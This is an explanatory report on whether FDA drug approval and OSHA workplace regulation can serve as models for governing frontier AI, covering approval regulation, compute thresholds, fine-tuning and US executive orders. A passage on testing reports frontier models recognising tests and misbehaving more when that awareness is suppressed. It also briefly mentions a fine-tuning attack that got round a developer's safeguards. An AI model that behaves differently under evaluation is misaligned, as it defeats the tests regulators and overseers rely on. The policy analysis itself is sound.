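# FDA and OSHA regulation as models for governing frontier AI

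## What the FDA and OSHA do, and what frontier AI is

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) are American federal agencies that protect people from physical harm. The FDA oversees drugs, medical devices, most foods and some other products. OSHA oversees safety at work. People who want binding rules for the most capable AI systems often borrow from these agencies, though Congress designed neither with artificial intelligence in mind. Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked at a Senate hearing for an FDA-like regime covering large-scale deployment of AI. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) objected that such proposals had so far relied on "vague metaphors".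 He thought this was understandable early in a debate but undesirable once people discuss actual policies.

### How the FDA came to approve drugs before sale

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which patients had safely taken as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

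It was not illegal to sell the poison. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine points out that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. All but about six of the 240 gallons made were recovered, and those six caused the deaths. A few simple animal tests would have shown the danger.

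The deaths led Congress to pass a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law, which had been stalled for five years. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek court injunctions, according to the chapter on 1938 in the FDA's own history, *Part II*.

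The new rule had a large gap, because a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, received an application for Kevadon, a brand of thalidomide, which doctors in other countries prescribed for morning sickness. She thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate, and the company, Merrell, visited her office and telephoned constantly. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that she asked for more data every 60 days, which kept the application from taking effect. Researchers in Germany and Australia then linked the drug to severe limb defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

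Merrell had already distributed thalidomide to 1,200 American physicians, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the number of affected American births at 17. The law regulated the sale of new drugs but placed almost no limits on distributing them before sale. Drug makers routinely sent new medicines to doctors to "try them out" on patients, as Clarke describes in *50 Years Ago*.

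Congress closed both gaps in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not act. Manufacturers had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report serious side effects once it was on sale. According to *Part III* of the FDA's agency history, the law also tightened control over drug trials and required the informed consent of the patients in them.

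### The route of a new drug

A drug's sponsor, the company or institution that takes responsibility for it, starts with laboratory work, traditionally on animals. Congress ended the statutory requirement for animal tests in 2022 and let developers use other methods, such as cell-based assays and computer models, as Senator Booker's office explains. The sponsor then files an Investigational New Drug application, which sets out the laboratory results, the manufacturing process and the plan for testing the drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to review the plan and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. A separate review board of scientists and non-scientists must also approve the trial and make sure participants understand the risks.

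Trials on people run in phases, each larger than the last. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose, side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of effect, more safety data | About 33% |
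| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I complete Phase III successfully. The sponsor of a successful drug then files a New Drug Application containing all the animal and human data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of receipt, or six months for priority drugs. Most of the wait for approval comes earlier, during the trials. After approval, the agency can still require further studies of the drug.

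The amount of evidence a drug application needs has changed over time. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA long expected two large trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one.

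In February 2026 two FDA leaders declared that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default for approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former officials criticised how they had developed and announced the change (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). By July the agency's acting head was retreating from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, so the status of the new default is unclear. Anyone who proposes "FDA-style" approval for another industry therefore has to say how much evidence the applicant must provide.

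### Medical devices: approval and clearance

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 matched scrutiny to risk. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes about 1,700 generic types of device in three classes. Every device must meet baseline requirements called "general controls". Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, and about 74 percent of its types can be sold without first notifying the FDA. Class II devices, such as clinical mercury thermometers, must also meet "special controls" specific to their type. Class III covers the riskiest devices, including many that support or sustain life. These generally need pre-market approval, which means the maker may not sell the device until the FDA has evaluated the results of required tests and approved it.

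Many devices of low or moderate risk take a lighter route, named after section 510(k) of the Act. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, this standard is comparative, whereas full approval relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The FDA "clears" a device on the 510(k) route and "approves" one on the full route, which requires more proof. A new type of device with no predicate falls automatically into Class III, whatever its risk, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. Its maker can ask for a lower class through De Novo classification.

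The 510(k) route clears a new device because it is similar to an older one, called a predicate, so a flawed predicate undermines the clearance. The FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, 84 percent of them since 2012. The agency defends the route by reporting that fewer than 2 percent of 510(k) devices a year undergo a recall in either of its two more serious categories. That rate is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out devices whose faults nobody has noticed.

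### OSHA and the duties of employers

Congress created OSHA through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and placed it in the Department of Labor. The Act requires employers to comply with OSHA's standards, many of which are very specific. For instance, construction firms must generally protect workers from falls at heights of six feet or more, and a worker's exposure to noise may not average above 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The Act's general duty clause also requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, which lets OSHA act on dangers that no standard covers.

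OSHA enforces the Act mainly by inspection. Its officers usually arrive unannounced, and may come after a death or a worker's complaint or because the industry is dangerous. An employer can insist on a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). When the agency finds a violation, it issues a citation, which describes the problem, sets a date for fixing it and may carry a fine. The employer then has 15 working days to contest the citation before an independent commission, where OSHA must prove its case. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer whose wilful breach of a standard kills a worker commits a crime, with a maximum of six months in prison for a first conviction.

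Employers do not need OSHA's permission to open a factory or start a new process. The agency also cannot close a workplace on its own authority, and must ask a federal court for an order even when it sees an imminent danger.

### Judging a product and judging an employer

The FDA judges drugs and high-risk devices before they are sold, while OSHA judges an employer's conduct for as long as the business runs. Carpenter calls the drug model "approval regulation," which he defines as required experiments combined with a regulator's veto. He distinguishes it from inspections like OSHA's, which are not tied to reviewing new products. The FDA also inspects factories, however, and generally does not approve foods before sale.

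The FDA reviews a drug before it goes on sale, so a company with weak evidence has to pay for trials before it can sell anything. Under OSHA, an employer may run an untried process until somebody shows that it breaks a standard or the general duty. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry and its effects on society, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's power comes mainly from its control over market entry. It adds that this power drops sharply once a product is on sale, and that large technology firms already treat regulatory fines as an ordinary business expense. OSHA's maximum fines would have little effect on such firms. However, a regulator of conduct can examine how a company works from day to day, including work that never leads to a product for sale.

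### Frontier models and their release

Frontier AI systems are large neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network on very large amounts of data. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model that is at or near the highest capability at the time its developer builds it. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The set of frontier models changes quickly, because a model can drop out of it when a better one appears.

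**External deployment** means making a model available to outside users, through a public app or a connection that other companies build into their own products. **Internal deployment** means using the model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or help with research. A developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it. Rules that apply only at the point of sale would not cover internal use, much as the 1938 Act did not cover the thalidomide that Merrell gave to doctors.

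Models also change after their first training. **Fine-tuning** is further training, usually on a much smaller set of data, that adjusts what a model does or how it responds. The developer does this before release, and customers or other outsiders can sometimes do it later, so the model in use may differ from the one that was tested. A developer releases a model with **open weights** when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it as they like. In 1937 the FDA's inspectors could trace bottles through order slips and sales records, but a downloaded file is easy to copy, and the developer cannot dependably recover every copy.

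The harms that worry supporters of regulation range from bad advice to mass death. A **catastrophic failure** here means one that kills many people or does damage on a national scale or larger, possibly beyond repair. The sulfanilamide deaths fall well short of the upper end of that range. Both of the major American drug laws followed a disaster that the country could survive and study, but a law to prevent catastrophic failures may have to be passed before one happens.

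### What a regulatory analogy has to show

Tutt began the case for an FDA for algorithms by comparing complex drugs with "black-box" algorithms, since both produce effects that are hard to explain from their internal workings. The similarity is real, but it isn't enough to establish whether drug rules would work on algorithms. A regulatory instrument works in its original sector because certain conditions hold there, so an argument for borrowing it must name those conditions and show that they also hold in the new sector. For approval before sale, the conditions Carpenter lists include an identifiable product, a known producer and adverse events whose probability a regulator can estimate.

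The FDA's 510(k) route clears a medical device by comparing it with one already on the market. This makes sense to the extent that devices with similar designs and uses also have similar dangers. A developer that wanted to clear a new AI model by comparing it with last year's would have to show that this is also true of AI models. If a modest change in training could give a model a dangerous new ability, a finding of "substantial equivalence" would offer little protection.

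The conditions for effective testing can fail even for drugs. Animal tests would have shown that the elixir was toxic, but thalidomide was a harder case. WETA reports that the application noted the drug sedated people but did not put animals to sleep, even in huge quantities, and that Kelsey suspected different bodies metabolised it differently. A test protects the public only if it can detect the harm in question. Within AI, the AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods carry over best to a finished application with a definite use, and much less well to the general model underneath, because nobody can list that model's possible harms in advance.

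Regulation can sometimes create a missing condition, so the lack of one does not always rule out a proposal. Carpenter observes that the regulated "product" in drug law is partly a legal invention, built from categories such as the Investigational New Drug. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The same could happen with AI, but a proposal that relies on this has to explain who will develop the missing tests or categories and what will protect the public in the meantime.

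## Approval before release, and whether frontier models meet its conditions

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's power over new drugs. Carpenter calls this approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines as follows. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. This definition excludes an official who can block products on a whim, as well as an agency that collects excellent test results but has no power to refuse.

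Several other rules also apply before release, and people easily confuse them with approval.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides whether to release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that a product or project exists | The developer |
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over information, such as test results | The developer |
| Conformity assessment | Show that the product meets published standards | The developer, or sometimes an outside assessor, by applying the standards |
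| Approval | Run required tests and submit the results | The regulator, after judging the results |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the developers of some very large models to report certain test results to the government. The order required only disclosure, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk uses of AI, which checks a product against set standards. If the standards overlook a danger, a product can meet all of them and still be sold. Under approval regulation, an official who notices the gap can ask for another experiment, and the company has to run it or give up the sale.

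Carpenter and Ezell think testing rules and the veto strengthen each other. Drug companies follow the FDA's instructions for running a trial because they cannot get a drug approved without the results.

### From algorithms to frontier models

Tutt wrote "An FDA for Algorithms" about complex algorithms in general, years before chatbots became popular. He noted that the FDA had met steep resistance at every stage of its history, and hoped that a regulator of algorithms could learn from that history. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for algorithms to go through trials like those for drugs. They wanted the level of scrutiny to vary, much as the FDA has more power over medicines than over nutritional supplements. The AI Now Institute has collected these and later versions of the idea.

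By 2023 proposals for approval before release had narrowed to the largest models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at the same Senate hearing as Marcus and proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself. That year Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Congress passed no licensing law, and by July 2024 AI Now thought that any compulsory pre-market scrutiny seemed a long way off.

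In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He said that a drug company has to persuade the FDA, at a cost of something like a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, also covers the remarks, which he made on a podcast. A longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), adds that he had just attended a closed briefing for American senators, where the idea of making developers prove safety before release came up. He left slightly more hopeful, though he pointed out that senators who attend such a briefing already worry about AI. A compulsory system would go well beyond the voluntary government testing that some American developers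 already accept.

### What a veto is supposed to achieve

A developer that decides when to release its own model will tend to stop testing sooner than the public would like. Suppose the developer earns 100 from a release if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer loses 400 and everyone else loses 9,500. On average, the developer gains from a release if it thinks the chance of danger is below 20 percent. A regulator that counts everyone's losses would allow the release only if the chance were below 1 percent, or a somewhat higher threshold if it also counted the benefits to users. A developer whose tests have brought the chance down to 5 percent would like to stop there, but a regulator that can block the release gives it a reason to continue.

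These numbers are invented, but Carpenter and Ezell find the same logic in economists' and political scientists' formal models of approval regulation. The regulator sets a higher bar than the firm would, so the firm runs more experiments and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost of approval comes from those experiments rather than from the agency's decision.

This argument carries over to AI fairly well. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, argues that large-scale harms would fall on whole populations while developers and users kept most of the rewards. Developers sometimes hold a model back voluntarily. According to IT之家, OpenAI had shelved its newest model shortly before Hinton spoke because of worries about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. A veto is for cases where a developer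 would not do this. However, the argument also needs tests that can change the regulator's mind. If no available experiment could lower the estimated danger from 5 percent to 1 percent, the veto would amount to a ban, unless officials gave way and approved models on weak evidence.

Supporters also expect approval to produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. Kapczynski focuses on the incentives that led drug companies to study their own products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that others can use the results. Drug developers give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency reworks for the public. The FDA also does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. AI developers have commercial reasons to keep such information private. AI Now wants a regulator to ask for evidence of benefits as well as safety, since officials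 can't weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured. It admits that this is difficult for general-purpose models, whose makers rarely claim anything specific enough to test.

The history of drug regulation only partly supports the knowledge argument. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the agency's ideas about phased trials. A regulator with a veto could probably speed up the science of testing AI, but is less likely to create that science alone.

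Finally, a company that will need approval again has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Drug companies earn more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company depends on its next approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in AI "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". Products age even faster there than in medicine, so AI companies should depend on their next approval too.

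Drug companies behave less encouragingly after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers committed to carrying out further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments. They presumably expected to need the FDA's approval again, so the prospect of future approvals seems to encourage compliance much more before a product's release than after it.

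### An identifiable product

A veto has these good effects only under certain conditions, most of which drug regulators can take for granted. Carpenter and Ezell set out these conditions and find large gaps in how well frontier AI meets them, though they think some gaps could close in time.

A drug regulator approves a specific molecule. Every tablet contains that molecule, so the agency can apply what it learns from thousands of patients to the next one. An AI regulator would find it harder to define what it was approving, because fine-tuning and other changes can alter a model's risks after testing. It would also need a rule for deciding whether a model counts as new when, for instance, a developer trains it with almost the same design and data as an earlier one.

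Most proposals identify the models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them. Researchers call this "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Salvador also considers compute strongly correlated with risk.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) disputes how long this will remain true. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge, general dataset, and it has traditionally used most of the compute. Nearly every major rule in force or in draft in early 2025 was written on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. If developers improve their models in other ways, a threshold based on pretraining will miss some important models. Thresholds can also become outdated quickly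 because developers learn to build better models with fewer resources. Salvador notes that on a widely used test of knowledge, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* concludes from problems like these that regulation should target frontier companies, including all their models, research practices and approach to safety, rather than individual models. Regulators would no longer need to define a product. But this would also weaken the link between a particular product and its own test results, which is central to approval. The result would be more like OSHA's supervision of employers than the FDA's review of drugs.

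### One approved model, changed twice

Suppose a developer wins approval for a model that it offers to other companies online. The regulator has seen tests of one set of weights running behind the developer's own safeguards, so it is clear at this point what the regulator has approved.

When a biotechnology company fine-tunes an approved model on its laboratory manuals to help staff plan experiments, the weights change. If the approval covers only the exact weights that were tested, the company is using an unapproved product, as is every other customer that fine-tunes a model, and the regulator would face an unmanageable number of applications. An approval that extends to everything descended from the original model would cover models that nobody has tested. This is a practical worry, because researchers have used a developer's own fine-tuning service to get round its safeguards, in an attack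 that Salvador cites.

The best solution is probably for the regulator to approve changes as well as models. The developer would test how far fine-tuning can shift the model's behaviour, and the regulator would approve a range of permitted changes. It might allow fine-tuning only through the developer's service, on data that the developer screens, and require the main safety tests to be repeated afterwards. If the biotechnology company's version passed, it would count as an approved variant. This depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, so it would not work for open-weight models. Researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but Carpenter and Ezell treat it as an open question how much this will help.

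Next, a software firm takes the biotechnology company's version and gives it tools, including a web browser, a way to run computer code and an account with a supplier of laboratory materials. The weights have not changed, so a regulator that defines the product by its weights has to treat this as the model it already knows. But a model that could previously only describe an experiment can now order the materials for it. If the regulator saw only tests of written answers, its evidence does not cover these new abilities.

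The nearest equivalent in medicine is a doctor who prescribes an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed. American doctors are allowed to do this, though their training, licensing and the threat of lawsuits limit them. The software firm belongs to no comparable profession. Carpenter and Ezell also expect companies that build on a model to have less expertise than its developer and little access to the developer's private information about it, so the firm may be unable to test the combination properly.

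The software firm is still using the approved weights, but the approval is no longer much evidence that the whole system is safe. A regulator could require the firm to apply for approval of the whole system. This would be closer to the review of finished applications that AI Now prefers, and it would bring in far more applicants, many of them small.

### Identifiable firms

Every new drug has a sponsor that the regulator can hold responsible. Patents help identify drug makers, because a company has to publicly claim a molecule to profit from it.

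The developers of the leading AI models are also easy to identify, mainly because training costs so much. Salvador estimated that the largest training investment up to 2017 was $600,000, and that the most capable models of 2024 cost more than $100 million. If only a few companies can afford to compete, a regulator can get to know all of them, and each can pay for staff to work with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in industries with few firms, though they say nobody has shown this.

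This condition therefore holds quite well for developers of frontier models, at least while training remains expensive, but much less well for companies that fine-tune those models or build products on them.

The FDA pays for much of its reviewing with fees from the companies it reviews, and the AI Now Institute thinks this gives the industry leverage over the agency. If an AI regulator depended on fees from only four or five developers, they could have even more leverage over it.

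### Tests that measure known risks

Frontier models are probably further from meeting this condition than any of the others. Carpenter and Ezell name it, together with enforcement, as the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

Regulators know where to look for most of the risk from a new drug, even though in theory any number of things could go wrong. For example, the liver breaks down many drugs, and some of them can damage it. Researchers know how to detect this damage, how to estimate its probability and what tends to follow, up to the need for a transplant. A field of medicine also studies what cancer drugs do to the heart. Many harms are common enough to appear in large trials, although even these trials miss rare ones.

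Nobody has a list like this for frontier models. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because people may not be able to list the events either. A more capable model can cause a kind of harm that no earlier model could.

Red-teaming is a common kind of test in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, often by acting as attackers. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to a bank stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare in an imagined crisis. Both methods depend on their designers' imagination. The stress tests that officials and banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

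Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Drug regulators don't face this problem, because a molecule acts on the body in the same way during a trial as after it. Carpenter and Ezell raised the problem in 2024, based on early research, and the evidence has grown since. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators found frontier models writing in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed this recognition. The effect varies between models and between tests, so some good results are still informative, but a regulator can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did under test.

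Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions whenever the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers uncovered this by measuring emissions on the road. A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, but the remedy may be partly the same. Testers can make their scenarios harder to distinguish from ordinary use. They can also study a model's internal workings, though in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it unsettled whether this gives useful information about large models. Carpenter and Ezell expect several imperfect methods to work better together than any one alone. That is plausible, but regulators would still know much less about a model's risks than they do about a drug whose probability of causing liver damage is known.

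### Visible testing and visible development

When a company tests a drug on people, many outsiders know about it, because the company has filed an Investigational New Drug application and hospitals, review boards and statisticians take part in the trial. Even so, companies don't report many important trials, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. It could leave a bad result unreported, and it may keep no proper record of some internal tests.

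Bank supervision gives an idea of how much work close observation takes, and nothing on its scale exists for AI developers. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and each quarter regulators observe hundreds of indicators for every bank they oversee.

This is probably the easiest gap for a law to close, because drug trials became visible largely through legal and professional rules. A regulator could agree on the tests with the developer in advance, require a log of every run, and give independent auditors enough access to repeat the important ones.

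The regulator also has to know that a model exists. Unapproved medicines are hard to sell widely in the United States because insurers pay for listed drugs and licensed professionals prescribe them. AI has few such gatekeepers. AI Now points out that the companies and public bodies that buy AI systems often use them on other people, such as job applicants or suspects. These buyers have less reason to reject a harmful product than a doctor who owes a duty to the patient.

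Large training runs do leave physical traces, however. They need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity and money, and the companies that rent out computing power could notice and report them. This is the strongest argument for using compute as a marker, and it supports registration as much as approval. The argument is much weaker for fine-tuning and small models, which leave much fainter traces.

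The veto might also need to begin before release. A drug that fails in development is usually shelved and does no harm, but a thief could steal a trained model before its release, and the developer could already be using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a gradual route to such a rule. Developers would begin by notifying the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually some runs might need permission in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The weakness of any approval before training is that the regulator has no model to test yet and must judge predictions instead.

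### Enforcing a refusal

Like the makers of approved drugs, the leading AI developers in the United States are known companies with a valuable market to lose. Small laboratories that do not report their work and developers in other countries would be harder to regulate. Unlike a dangerous drug, which mostly hurts the people who take it, a dangerous model could cause damage far from where its developer trained it, so a strict American regulator would offer limited protection against a model from a country with weaker rules. Strict rules might also push some development abroad.

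Carpenter and Ezell offer one reassuring precedent. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American approach rather than pulling American standards down, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. AI regulators may not have as long to wait for other countries to tighten their rules.

An American law would also have to survive court challenges. The FDA's control over a drug begins when a company markets it, and the AI Now Institute suggests that a rule about selling AI might raise fewer free-speech objections than a rule about marketing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the stronger claim that approval regulation of frontier AI would be constitutional.

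Even a lawful and enforceable veto can become a formality. AI Now warns of "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork and nobody examines the product closely. This seems more likely when the regulator lacks good tests, because it then has little besides paperwork to examine.

### Salvador's scheme

*Certified Safe* is the fullest attempt to answer these objections. Salvador borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, than from the FDA. He thinks a frontier model is developed much like an aircraft, with a design stage, a few expensive months of production, a prototype to test, and then wide use.

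Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that would oversee any model a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. No model had reached that level when Salvador wrote, but developers have since passed it. The process would have five phases, and the developer would need the regulator's agreement at the end of each to continue.

1. While it is still forming its ideas, the developer talks informally with the regulator and reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects below the threshold normally leave the process here, but the regulator can keep one that has an unusual design.
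2. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the data, the training timetable and the planned use. It also sets out its safety measures and its protection against theft, and predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training. A board of independent experts and officials checks the application.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a Certification Basis. This is a list of requirements that the model must meet before release, with a plan of experiments for each.
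4. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the developer may lawfully release it.
5. After release, the developer has to keep up the required safety and security measures.

The scheme cleverly gives developers a reason to predict capabilities accurately, because predicting too much means paying for unnecessary precautions and predicting too little risks a pause in training. A run of accurate predictions would also be some evidence that the developer understands what it is building, which partly makes up for the lack of a model to test at that stage. Salvador acknowledges that developers can forecast a model's general performance from its compute and data but may still miss a particular new ability until it appears.

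Salvador's proposal covers models but not the systems that other companies build on them, so the software firm in the earlier example, which added tools to a model, would need no approval. He also lists five major challenges. A developer might deploy a model secretly, most easily inside its own company. The compute threshold might not separate dangerous models from safe ones. The process might slow American innovation. Nobody yet has a complete list of the requirements that would make a model fit for release, and nobody has reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. The last two challenges are the most serious, because the whole process leads up to the Certification Basis, and at present the regulator would not know what it should contain.

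Aviation may also be a less reassuring model than Salvador suggests. He points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but that count excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX as a new version of a much older design, and flight-control software added to the new version played a central part in both crashes. Even in an industry with mature tests, regulators can approve a modified product that turns out to be unsafe.

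### Whether the conditions could develop in time

Drug regulation also began without a veto, and Carpenter and Ezell reckon the approval system took most of a century to evolve. They think regulators could learn much of what they would need to know from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting. Salvador also allows for a gradual start, with approval required before release at first and later before training as well. Meanwhile, he wants researchers to improve tests and compute tracking, and policymakers to begin writing down what would make a model ready for release.

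Carpenter and Ezell recognise an objection to this patient approach, which is that a catastrophic failure might leave no opportunity to apply the lesson. Hinton guesses that things could be much worse within a year or two, according to IT之家. If he is even roughly right, an approval system would have to begin before its tests were ready, and the law would have to specify what happens to a model when nobody can yet show whether it is safe.

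## Voluntary testing, licensing and stop orders in the United States

People use the phrase "FDA for AI" for at least three arrangements, which differ most in what happens to a model when nobody can show whether it is safe. In voluntary testing, a developer lets the government examine a model before release, then decides for itself whether to release it. Licensing, a form of approval regulation, makes release unlawful until the regulator agrees. A stop order lets the government halt or withdraw a model that its developer was free to release without permission.

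| | Voluntary testing | Licence | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case | Nobody | The developer | The government |
| Standard | None that binds the developer | Safe enough to release, as the law defines it | Dangerous enough to halt, as the law defines it |
| If the government does nothing | The developer can release the model | The model stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as consent | The model stays available |
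| Appeal | No formal decision to appeal | Against a refusal | Against the order, often after it takes effect |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a law treats a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as too high, and the best tests leave experts unsure whether a new model's chance is 0.5 percent or 5 percent. A developer that needs a licence can't release the model, because it can't show that the risk is below the limit. But if the model can be sold unless the government justifies a stop order, it goes on sale, because the government can't show that the risk is above the limit. Tests of frontier models are currently weak enough that this situation would probably be common.

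A licensing law can also shift the burden to the regulator by setting a deadline. The 1938 drug law treated a drug as approved if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. Under such a law, an overworked regulator approves any product it fails to review in time.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that AI models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this would require a licence, and the developer would have to prove that its model is safe to get one.

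The White House was preparing a much milder measure. Politico published a leaked draft of an executive order on 22 May, and officials appeared ready to have President Trump sign it. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, they had even invited leading AI executives before abruptly postponing the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role. Neither change affects whether developers must take part, so the earlier draft was apparently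 voluntary too.

The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to set up the process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyber operations. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government early access and help choose "trusted partners", who receive the model next. The partners are meant to use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

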